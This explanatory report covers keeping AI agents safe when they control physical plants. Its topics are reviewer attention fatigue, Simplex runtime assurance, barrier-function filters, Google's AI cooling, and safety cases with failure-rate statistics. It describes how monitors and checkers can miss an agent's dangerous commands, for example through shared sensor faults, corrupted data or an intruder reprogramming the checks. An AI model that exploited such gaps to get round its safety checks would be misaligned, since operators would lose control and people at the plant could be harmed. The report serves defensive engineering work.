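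The results also show that a second check can add little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the checker missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it would now ask users for approval less often. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so engineers at a real plant would probably be more careful. The commands were also for computers, not valves or breakers. Even so, Bainbridge's account of attention predicts a fall like the one from 17% to 5%, and we should expect something similar at a plant whose staff approve hundreds of requests a day.

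Inattentive approval would also distort Microsoft's rules for promoting agents, which count how often people override an agent. Suppose 5% of an agent's proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 13.6% of those. The override rate is about 0.7%. If another agent is wrong 0.5% of the time and its reviewers catch every mistake, its override rate is 0.5%. The two rates are similar, although the first agent is wrong ten times as often.

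An operator could measure the reviewers' attention by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request, as Anthropic's study did. It shouldn't do this often. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer that appears to fail more than it really does.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected many of those plans over taste rather than danger, but they did read them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense if reviews are few and the reviewer has time for each.

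### The case for acting alone

Sometimes there is no time for a review. Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The process safety time determines which failures these are.

*The Evolution of Automation at Google* describes an example from conventional automation. In 2008, Google's engineers were moving the company's advertising databases to a system that regularly shifted programs between machines. Each shift of a main database required a failover, a switch to a standby copy, which took people 30 to 90 minutes but had to take less than 30 seconds. A program called Decider, completed in 2009, met that limit 95% of the time, and the failure of a single database no longer woke anyone up.

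The volume of work can also rule out approvals. At one hardware repair every 35 minutes per network, an operator with 100 such networks would have about 4,100 repairs a day. One person approving them around the clock would have 21 seconds for each.

Some arguments for speed are overstated, though. Liu and colleagues write that a failure that needs a person will almost certainly break a promise of 99.9% availability, because they put the allowed downtime at about four minutes a month, which is the figure for 99.99%. A 99.9% promise allows about 43 minutes, which gives an engineer with a laptop a reasonable chance of fixing a fault.

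Software also works at night, when a person may be asleep or half an hour away, and follows a procedure the same way every time. Google considers this consistency the main benefit of automating well-understood tasks, since nobody does a job identically hundreds of times. However, software repeats its mistakes just as consistently. One of Google's programs assumed that a machine held no data if its first disk was unused. Engineers had deliberately left that disk unused on every machine in a large storage cluster, so the program wiped the entire cluster, though Google had other copies of the data.

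This benefit is harder to get from a language-model agent, because the agent may respond differently to the same fault on different nights. Malik lists consistent quality as an advantage of his system and the randomness of language models as a problem. Both can be true if the model only chooses among tested playbooks and conventional software carries out the steps.

When a fault is routine and the system has plenty of spare capacity, an agent working within firm limits is often a better choice than a tired person clicking "approve". People's time is better spent deciding which types of incident an agent may handle, reviewing unusual plans and investigating requests that the limits blocked.

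Engineers also need practice. Suppose an agent handles 950 of a site's 1,000 incidents a month. Ten engineers share the other 50, which are the hardest, and nobody learns on the easy ones. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or train on a simulator if that isn't practical. The site could reserve 50 of the routine incidents for its engineers, who would resolve them more slowly than the agent.

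## How are an agent's commands kept within safe physical limits?

An agent with permission to move a chilled-water valve can still close it at the wrong moment. Permissions limit which commands an agent can send, but the harm from a permitted command depends on temperatures, pressures and speeds that change from minute to minute. Engineers therefore add protection that works even when the controller is wrong, whether it is a person, a fixed rule or an AI model.

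### Stops, relief valves and trips

The simplest protection is a mechanical stop, a piece of metal that can keep a valve at least 20% open so that some water always flows. It needs no power, sensor or software, and nobody can override it remotely. But it also keeps the valve from closing fully in an emergency, so if a pipe bursts, someone needs a second valve to shut off the water.

A relief valve protects against excess pressure. A spring holds it shut until the pressure in the pipe overcomes the spring, and then it opens and lets fluid out. If an agent runs a pump at full speed against a closed valve, the relief valve opens regardless of what the control software is doing. Relief valves can corrode or stick, so people have to test them.

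An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. For example, a chiller can freeze and burst its tubes if its compressor runs when water isn't flowing, so many chillers have a switch that detects flow. If an electrician wires that switch into the compressor's starting circuit, a start command has no effect until water is flowing. Writing the same rule into the program that accepts the agent's commands is cheaper but weaker, because a single bug or intruder could compromise both the program and the rule.

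An interlock protects only what its designers meant it to protect. In July 2026, Google's chillers shut down when their water stopped flowing. The shutdown may well have saved the chillers, but the hall still reached 44 °C.

Refineries and chemical plants, where a failure can kill people, add a safety instrumented system. Its sensors, computer, and valves or breakers are separate from those of the ordinary control system. On a boiler, for example, it might cut off the fuel if two out of three pressure sensors read too high. If each sensor has a 1% chance of missing dangerous pressure, independently of the others, the chance that at least two miss it is about 0.03%. Requiring two high readings also prevents a single faulty sensor from shutting the boiler down unnecessarily. An agent should have no way to change the safety system's settings.

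Engineers call this kind of automatic shutdown a trip. Trips are reliable because they are simple, with a fixed limit and a fixed response. But each one stops the equipment, so an operator who lets an agent run a plant and relies on trips alone might have to restart the plant often. Runtime assurance uses an independent checker to block or replace an untrusted controller's commands when safety is at risk, ideally long before anything trips.

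### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Simplex has three parts:

- The **advanced controller** normally runs the plant. It performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. This would be the AI agent.
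- The **baseline controller** is simple enough for engineers to verify. It keeps the plant safe, perhaps inefficiently.
- The **decision module** watches the plant and switches between the two controllers.

The main difficulty is choosing when to switch to the baseline controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, where the plant is currently within its safety limits, from recoverable states, where the baseline controller can keep it within them from then on. Because physical systems have inertia, switching in some admissible states is too late to keep the plant within its limits.

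The invented server hall warms by 0.1 °C per second without cooling and suffers damage above 40 °C. Its baseline controller starts the standby pump and opens the valve fully, and the hall stops warming 60 seconds later. The temperature could rise by 6 °C in that time, so the hall is recoverable only up to 34 °C. If the decision module checks the hall every ten seconds, the temperature could also rise by 1 °C between checks, so the module should switch to the baseline controller at 33 °C. If it switched at 36 °C, the hall would still be within its limit but would reach 42 °C before the cooling water arrived.

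One pass might go like this:

1. The agent proposes to close the valve from 60% to 40%.
2. The decision module reads the temperature.
3. Below 33 °C, the module passes the command to the valve.
4. At 33 °C or above, it discards the command and gives control to the baseline controller.
5. Once the hall is safe and stable, the module can return control to the agent.

The last step, returning control to the agent, needs its own threshold. If the module returned control at 32.9 °C, the agent might immediately warm the hall again, and control would keep switching between the two. An operator could require the hall to stay below 28 °C for ten minutes before the module returns control.

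Simplex is attractive for AI because engineers can't prove much about a large neural network, and with Simplex they have to verify only the baseline controller and the decision module. They can also replace the agent with a newer version without repeating the proof. Simplex predates current AI, and *S3A* (2012) lists earlier uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics. Some military jets have a related system that takes over when a crash into the ground is imminent. Its baseline controller performs a predefined roll and pull-up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

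### Checking each plan

For a complicated plant, engineers may not be able to build a baseline controller that they can verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that instead checks every plan just before the plant uses it. At each step, the agent proposes one command, and a baseline controller extends it into a plan that ends in a state the system can hold indefinitely. A decision module simulates the plan and, if it is safe throughout, stores it and carries out the first command. Otherwise, the module continues with the last plan it stored.

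In the server hall, the agent might propose setting the valve to 30% for the next minute. The baseline controller adds a final step to the plan, which is to open the valve fully and leave it open. The simulation predicts a peak of 34 °C, so the module accepts the plan and sets the valve to 30%. A minute later, the agent proposes closing the valve completely, and the predicted peak is 41 °C. The module rejects the new plan and opens the valve fully, which is the next step of the plan it had already accepted.

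Mehmood and colleagues prove that this is always safe if the first stored plan is safe and the module accepts only safe plans. At every step the module either keeps its safe plan or replaces it with another, so it always has one. This holds even if either controller is wrong, and if a check takes too long, the old plan continues. Because a module could be safe simply by rejecting everything, they also prove that an agent keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe way out and the other two parts work perfectly.

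In one simulation, 15 F-16 jets had to cross a circle at the same time. With neural networks alone in control, two collided. With the checks, all the jets stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and ended up flying in something like a roundabout.

### Correcting a command with a barrier function

Simplex takes control away from the agent entirely. A control barrier function instead lets engineers change a command only as much as safety requires. They define a function h(x) of the plant's state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe. A filter then requires every command to satisfy

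h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now), with γ between 0 and 1.

The safety margin h may therefore shrink by at most a fraction γ in each step. If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative.

For example, if a hall has a limit of 35 °C, the margin is h = 35 − T, where T is the hall's temperature. At 30 °C, h is 5. With γ = 0.2, h must be at least (1 − 0.2) × 5 = 4 after the next step, so the temperature may be at most 31 °C. If the filter predicts that the agent's command would give 32.5 °C, it replaces the command with the nearest one that gives 31 °C or less.

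To find that command, the filter needs a model of the hall. Suppose the servers warm the hall by 6 °C a minute and a fully open valve removes 7 °C a minute, with smaller openings removing proportionally less. The agent asks for a valve position of 50%:

- The predicted temperature is 30 + 6 − 3.5 = 32.5 °C, which is too high.
- To reach exactly 31 °C, the valve has to remove 5 °C, so it must be 5/7 open, or about 71%.
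- The filter sends 71% instead of 50%.

If the agent keeps requesting too little cooling, the hall can warm to 31.8 °C in the following minute and 32.4 °C the minute after. After ten minutes it would reach about 34.5 °C, still below the limit. A smaller γ allows less warming per step. The first step could reach only 30.25 °C with γ = 0.05, compared with 35 °C with γ = 1.

The filter works only if an acceptable command exists. If the servers work harder and produce enough heat to warm the hall by 8 °C a minute, the hall still warms by 1 °C a minute with the valve fully open. At 32 °C the rule allows a rise of only 0.6 °C, so no valve position is acceptable. The operator then needs another way to reduce the heat, such as shutting down servers.

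*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, gives the continuous-time version, which limits how fast h may fall at each instant. For data centres, *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes a similar filter that uses a thermodynamic model of the hall to guide a learning controller.

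Correcting a controller's commands may also work better than training it to avoid bad ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a learned controller whose commands were corrected. It exceeded temperature limits far less often than one that was only penalized for exceeding them, but it had also begun by imitating existing controls, which may explain part of the difference.

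### Google's data-centre cooling

The main deployed example is an AI system that DeepMind and Google built to cool Google's data centres. In 2016 it only made recommendations, which operators carried out if they agreed. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this version cut cooling energy by around 40%. The operators found the recommendations too much effort to carry out, and asked whether the system could do it for them.

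By August 2018, an AI system was directly controlling the cooling of several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a loop that runs every five minutes. The system sends readings from thousands of sensors to the cloud, where neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperatures. It picks the actions that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints and sends them to the data centre, where a local control system checks them again before carrying them out.

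Google lists eight safeguards:

- **Before a command takes effect**, the system discards actions it has low confidence in, and both the cloud system and the local one check the rest.
- **During operation**, the system monitors the plant for violations and keeps in constant contact with the site.
- **If something goes wrong**, it switches automatically to a neutral state and makes the transfer gradually. Conventional rules are ready to take over, and operators can override the AI at any time.

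The arrangement resembles Simplex, with conventional rules as the baseline controller, though Gamble and Gao don't claim to have proved it safe. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

Gamble and Gao report that performance was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. They measured performance in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. A 30% improvement would take a plant from 0.60 kilowatts per ton to 0.42.

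This is a comparison with the past, so other changes to the plant or the weather could have contributed. The published graph shows a trailing twelve-month average. If the early averages included months before the AI took control, some of the rise came from those months dropping out of the average. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that the 2016 figure has also been criticized for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

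### Two buildings, alternate days

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial that used a much better comparison. The researchers worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls, to adapt the data-centre system to two other sites. One was a university's chiller plant, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

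The AI and Trane's rules controlled each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI saved about 9% at the university and 13% at the other building. These figures are more convincing than Google's 30%. They may understate the benefit at an ordinary plant because engineers had tuned the existing rules before the trial. The AI saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when there were few other ways to run the equipment.

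The controller handled its two kinds of limit differently. There were 59 limits on actions, such as the range of a set point, and it could guarantee these by never proposing anything outside them. There were also 24 limits on measurements, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. It could only predict those, which it did with ten neural networks. It discarded an action if

μ + α · σ > limit

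where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is how much they disagree (the standard deviation), and α was set to 1. With a limit of 45 °F, an average of 44.4 °F passes if the standard deviation is 0.5 °F but fails if it is 0.8 °F. From up to 100,000 candidates, the controller usually chose the remaining action with the best energy forecast. About 5% of the time it tried a promising but uncertain one, in order to learn.

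Luo and colleagues say they could not guarantee that measurements would stay within their limits. The AI kept them within the limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional rules did.

If the AI exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance, control automatically returned to Trane's rules. This also happened several times when the limits conflicted and left no permitted action. Someone at Trane then had to flip a switch before the AI could resume. This is stricter than a Simplex module that switches back without human approval, and it gives people a chance to find out what went wrong.

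The trial also showed that the model's energy predictions initially did not depend on the controller's actions. The old rules had almost always produced the same action in the same conditions, so the model could predict energy use well from the conditions alone. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the problem. The team found it by changing one action at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as an engineer would expect. Operators could use the same test on any model that a safety filter relies on.

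### What has followed

By 2026 AI cooling was a commercial product, but public evidence for it was limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trials with Trane as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites results published in 2025, in which a controller that learned from recorded data achieved savings of 14% to 21% in a production data centre.

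Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the double-digit savings companies report are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve. It notes that Google's ten-year-old figure of up to 40% is still the industry's best-known benchmark.

Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's 2018 account, now runs Phaidra. Its website, *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure*, announces a 2026 project on "agentic liquid cooling" with the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Applied Digital. Another project, with Aligned Data Centers, supplies insights to human operators. These vendor announcements include no measured results, so they are evidence that companies are buying such systems, but not that the systems work.

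### Where language models fit

Google's controller was a set of neural networks trained for one job. A language model is slower, its answers vary, and it can produce a plausible set point that is badly wrong. Du and Chan conclude that it should act as a slow supervisor, while a fast and verified controller runs the equipment. They sort existing systems by the model's role:

| Role of the language model | Example in a server hall | Guarantee that remains |
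|---|---|---|
| Design | Writes a valve-control program, which engineers verify before anyone uses it | Strong |
| Supervision | Picks a new set point every few minutes, and a verified loop moves the valve | The loop stays stable if a filter checks the set points |
| Direct control | Sends valve positions itself | Weak, and dependent on an outside filter |

Control engineers already have tools for some of a supervising model's faults, because those faults resemble delayed signals and lost messages. If the model takes 45 seconds to answer, its set point is based on readings that are 45 seconds old. If it fails to answer, the control loop keeps the old set point.

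Wrong answers are harder to deal with. If a set point is never more than 2 °C too high, a stable loop should let the hall settle no more than about 2 °C too warm. But nothing in a language model prevents it from outputting 240 °C instead of 24 °C, so the operator has to set the limits, for example by having the loop reject set points outside 22–27 °C. Limiting how fast the set point can change is also useful, because switching between 22 °C and 27 °C every minute could wear out the equipment even though both values are allowed.

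According to Du and Chan, the argument that a stable system remains stable under a bounded error is a design template rather than a theorem. Almost none of the systems they review has been proven stable, and they call this lack of proofs the field's central open problem.

*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) shows how a filter can work in a factory. A language model proposes changes to the controller of a machine that processes material from one roll to another. Each change must first run safely in simulation. The filter checks that the machine stays within its limits, that its torque doesn't change abruptly enough to damage the motors, and that the change doesn't make control worse. The filter needs an explicit rule to catch a change that is safe but useless, which an experienced engineer would notice without one.

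Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. For an agent that wants to save energy by slowing a pump, their three layers might check the following:

1. Before looking at the plant: is this what the operator asked for, and does policy allow it?
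2. Just before acting: is the plant in a condition for which engineers approved the agent? If the standby pump is in pieces, it may not be.
3. While the pump slows down: are flow and temperature staying within their limits?

Each layer has a probability of working, given that the previous ones worked. If all three are 99%, the whole chain works about 97% of the time (0.99³). Bensalem and colleagues therefore use "guarantee" in a weaker sense than a mathematician would. They acknowledge in their position paper that nobody yet has a good way to estimate these probabilities for language-model agents, whose successive actions are not independent.

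Some experimental evidence supports checking during an action as well as before it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 randomised trials with simulated robots. Several methods were about equally good at blocking forbidden actions in advance. But when conditions changed after an approved action had started, systems without runtime monitoring always carried on unsafely. Monitoring was a large improvement, but it still failed to stop the unsafe action in 22.2% of these cases, and it was tested only in simulation.

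### Where the guarantees fail

A safety proof covers only the conditions it assumes, and real equipment can violate these in several ways.

**The model of the plant may be wrong.** In the hall with the 35 °C limit, the servers might warm the air by 8 °C a minute while the filter assumes 6 °C. The filter would open the valve to 71% and predict 31 °C, but the hall would reach 33 °C. The same error a minute later would take the hall to 35.4 °C, over the limit, although the filter had approved both commands. Assuming 8 °C from the start would prevent this, but the filter would then have to shut down servers whenever the hall passed 30 °C, even on days when they produced less heat.

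**Sensors may be wrong.** In one of Luo and colleagues' buildings, a chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main pipe. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F on the main pipe, the maximum allowed. This worked only while the difference between the thermometers stayed the same. If a technician had recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same set point would have produced 47 °F water until the AI adapted. If the main pipe's thermometer was the faulty one, the water was already too warm.

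**An actuator may be stuck.** If a cooling valve jams, filtering the agent's commands can't cool the hall. The monitor has to check that the valve moved and the temperature responded, and the operator needs a second way to make the hall safe, such as cutting power to the servers.

**The agent and the checker may share a fault.** Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's commands is dangerous and the checker misses 1% of those. If the agent's and checker's faults are independent, one dangerous command gets through in every 100,000 commands. If a tenth of the dangerous commands come from a bad sensor that the checker also uses, the checker misses that entire tenth and 1% of the rest, so about 11 in 100,000 get through. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of the same system remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which is a reason to use different algorithms or sensors for the backup.

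The safety checks should also run on a different computer from the main controller. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reprogrammed their controllers. *S3A* proposes putting the baseline controller and decision module on a separate chip that nobody can update remotely, so that an intruder who takes over the main controller can't change the safety checks too.

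**The fallback may be unsafe.** Opening the chilled-water valve fully is a good response to heat, but not if a pipe in the hall has burst. A fallback can also become outdated after people replace a pump or add servers. It may run only a few times a year, so nobody will notice that it is outdated unless they test it.

### When stopping is not safe

The easiest fallback is to stop. Mehmood and colleagues give as examples a car that pulls over and a drone that lands. Both can stay where they are indefinitely. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so they suggest having a group of aircraft fly in separate circles, which gives people time to intervene but is safe only until the fuel runs low.

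| System | Possible fallback | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor with a tested shutdown | Stop the feed and cool the reactor | Some reactors need cooling long after they stop |
| Server hall | Shut down the less important servers | Other services may depend on them |
| Power grid | Return to conventional control, and disconnect some customers if supply falls short | People who lose power may depend on it for heating or medical equipment |
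| Air-traffic communications | Switch to backup links, halt departures and increase the distance between aircraft | Aircraft already in the air still need radio and radar |

A power grid can't pause, because generation has to match demand at every moment. Air-traffic communications can't pause either. During the network failure that began in El Dorado, halting departures kept more aircraft from taking off, but controllers still had to guide those already flying. Blocking the faulty site was a better way to contain the failure because it left the rest of the network running.

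A state that is safe for one part of a system can also be dangerous for the whole, as when data centres in Virginia switched to backup power together in July 2026. An operator who gives many agents the same fallback should therefore test what happens when they all use it at once.

When a service must keep running, losing the agent should disrupt it as little as possible. Routers can often keep forwarding traffic with their last good settings, and power plants can return to the set points they had before the agent took over. But old settings become less suitable as demand changes. A fixed generator schedule that works at 3 a.m. may leave a grid short of power when demand rises later in the morning, so someone has to take over before then.

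## What must be shown before an agent acts unsupervised?

An operator can surround an agent with limits, trips and safety filters and still not know whether it is good enough to act unsupervised. Engineers in fields such as railways and nuclear power justify trusting a system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for an AI agent has to start with a narrow task, because restarting a pump and opening a breaker have different hazards.

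### A safety case for restarting pumps

Suppose a campus of data centres has 500 chilled-water pumps, and 20 of them stop unexpectedly on an average day (all the figures for this campus are invented). Most need only a start command, and the operator wants an agent to send it without asking. The safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the agent's restarts are dangerous |
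| Operating conditions | The flow, pressure and leak sensors are working, the power supply is stable, and nobody has logged work on the pump |
| Hazards | See the next table |
| Limits | One restart per pump every half hour, no more than two pumps starting at once, and no access to valves or protection settings |
| Evidence | Results from tests and supervised operation, with the number of trials of each kind |
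| Withdrawal of approval | Any dangerous restart, a new version of the agent's model, a new type of pump, or a failed sensor check |

A restart is dangerous if the pump starts while one of these hazards is present:

| Hazard | Possible harm | Check before starting |
|---|---|---|
| A technician is working on the pump | Injury | The technician's own lock on the power switch |
| A pipe has burst | Water floods the hall | Leak sensor |
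| The outlet valve is shut | Trapped water overheats and damages the pump | Valve position |
| The motor is still hot from earlier starts | The motor burns out | Motor temperature and time since the last start |
| Many pumps start together | A breaker trips and stops more pumps | Number of pumps already starting |

The operator should fix this definition before the trials begin. Otherwise, someone may decide after a bad restart that it didn't count.

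At 20 restarts a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows about one dangerous restart every 500 days. That may be acceptable if the result is a damaged pump, but not if it is an injured technician, so protection against the first hazard relies on a lock that the agent can't override.

The case needs a second claim, because an agent that never restarted anything would satisfy the first. The operator might add that the agent gets at least 95% of healthy pumps running within two minutes. This claim is much easier to test, since a few hundred restarts are enough to estimate a rate near 95%.

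### What a clean record can show

Suppose the agent makes n restarts and none is dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous restarts is p, and the restarts are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record this long would be less than 5%.

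| Restarts, none dangerous | 95% upper bound | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 years |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 41 years |

The operator therefore needs more than four years of clean restarts to support the claim. A single dangerous restart raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which extends the trial to about six and a half years. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the claim requires, has a 26% chance of failing the test by making at least one dangerous restart in 30,000.

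Real restarts are often not independent. When a voltage dip stops 20 pumps at once and the agent treats them all the same way, the operator learns little more than from one restart. If all 30,000 restarts came in batches of 20, they might count as only 1,500 independent trials, which would give a bound of 1 in 500.

### Rates per restart and rates per hour

Engineers often compare failure rates with the safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and software-based safety systems. Level 4 is the strictest. The standard has one scale for failures per demand, meaning each occasion on which a safety function has to act, and another for failures per hour. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce both scales, along with the failure-free experience that the standard's guidance suggests for existing software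 at 95% confidence:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million (about 340 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
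| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

The amounts of experience follow the 3/n rule, applied to the strict end of each band.

The per-demand scale is for functions that rarely act, such as an emergency shutdown. PR electronics, a maker of industrial electronics, puts the dividing line at one demand a year. A function that must act 20 times a day belongs on the hourly scale.

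Mixing up the scales can make an agent look far better than it is. A rate of 1 dangerous restart in 10,000 is at the edge of SIL 3 per demand. At 20 restarts a day across the campus, that is about 1 dangerous restart in 12,000 hours, which is too frequent even for SIL 1. For each of the 500 pumps, it is about 1 in 6 million hours, which is within the SIL 2 band. Any rate in a safety case should therefore be labelled as per restart, per pump-hour or per hour for the whole site.

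None of these figures would qualify the agent for a SIL. SILs apply to safety functions, and restarting a pump to keep a service running may not be one. The numerical bands are for random hardware failures, according to the software company itemis's glossary, so the standard also sets requirements for how developers build the software.

### Why testing runs out

The most demanding systems need far lower failure rates than the pump agent. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that nobody could show, with the methods then available, that complex software meets such a target.

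Their argument starts with an observer who has no prior opinion about the software and sees it run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is only 50%. A 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours therefore requires observing a billion first.

Someone with good prior reasons to trust the software would need less testing, so Littlewood and Strigini considered where those reasons might come from. One possible source is the developer's earlier work. If ten earlier products all met the target, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is 11/12. That result is encouraging, but it is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Mathematical proofs can help more, but they apply to a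 description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Finding and fixing faults also gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time increased nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold.

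Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that if software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait over a million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

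They noted an exception for software that acts rarely but is quick to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 32 years for software that acts once an hour, and 16 days for software that acts once a month. Simulation also shortens testing for pump restarts. At one minute each, 30,000 simulated restarts take three weeks instead of four years. But they test the agent only on the simulator's pumps, and someone also has to check whether each restart was right.

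Daniels and Tudor object to the statistics themselves, because the formulas assume that the software has the same chance of failing on every run. They give examples where this is false. A program with a 16-bit counter could run correctly 65,535 times and then fail on the next run. A program that mishandles leap days could run for almost four years, from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and then fail on 29 February. They also doubt that a million copies running for an hour each are as informative as one copy running for a million hours.

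Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when the rest of a plant has them. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because both accept that a record without failures can't establish an extremely low failure rate. For a modest claim, such as a failure rate of 1 in 100, the 3/n rule is still useful if the trials cover the conditions the agent will face. A summer without failures, for example, is poor evidence of how the agent will handle frozen pipes. Several nuclear regulators take a sensible middle view in a common position published by ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator. They say assessors can't rely only on testing the finished code and must also examine how developers specified and built it.

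### What a separate protection layer changes

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing a plant so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. They cite guidelines for the UK nuclear industry, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

On the campus, the operator could wire a leak detector, a valve switch and a motor temperature switch into each pump's starting circuit. If this circuit fails to block 1 in 100 dangerous start commands, and its failures are independent of the agent's, then

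dangerous restarts = agent's dangerous commands × share that the circuit misses

1/10,000 = 1/100 × 1/100

The agent now only has to show a failure rate below 1 in 100, which takes 300 clean trials instead of 30,000. At 20 trials a day, that is 15 days instead of four years.

However, an agent that barely met this target would send a dangerous command every five days. The circuit would have to catch about 70 a year, and staff would have to investigate each one. A target of 1 in 1,000 for the agent would take five months to demonstrate. It would cut dangerous commands to about one every 50 days and leave some margin if the circuit is worse than expected.

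The multiplication is valid only if the two layers fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example in which three versions of a program run once a second and vote on each result. Each version is wrong once in a million runs. The chance that the vote fails within an hour is about 1 in 90 million if the versions' errors are independent, but could be as high as about 1 in 100 if they aren't. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too.

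Shared data can cause the same problem. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) describes a simulated electricity network with corrupted data. A checker that used the agent's own data approved 95% of unsafe requests, while one with independent readings approved 3.1%. The pump circuit should therefore have its own leak detector.

### From old records to live pumps

Before the agent controls any pumps, the operator can collect evidence in cheaper and safer ways. The usual order goes from old records to limited autonomy, and each stage misses something:

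| Stage | What happens | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | The agent sees the data from old pump stops and proposes actions | The effects of actions that nobody took at the time |
| Simulation | The agent controls a software model of the plant | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| Fault injection | Engineers cause faults on purpose, in the simulator or on a spare pump | Faults that nobody thought of |
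| Shadow operation | The agent sees live data, and the system logs its commands without executing them | The effects of its commands |
| Approved actions | A person approves each restart | How the agent performs without a reviewer |
| Limited autonomy | The agent restarts a few pumps on its own | Rare events, and what happens when it controls every pump |

Replay is a good first stage because it puts nobody at risk, but old incidents include few dangerous cases. Suppose the campus has records of 2,000 stops, and the outlet valve was shut in ten of them. Even if the agent handles all 2,000 correctly, ten trials are so few that it could still miss as many as 26% of shut valves. Published incident reports may also be in a language model's training data, so replaying a famous outage is a weak test.

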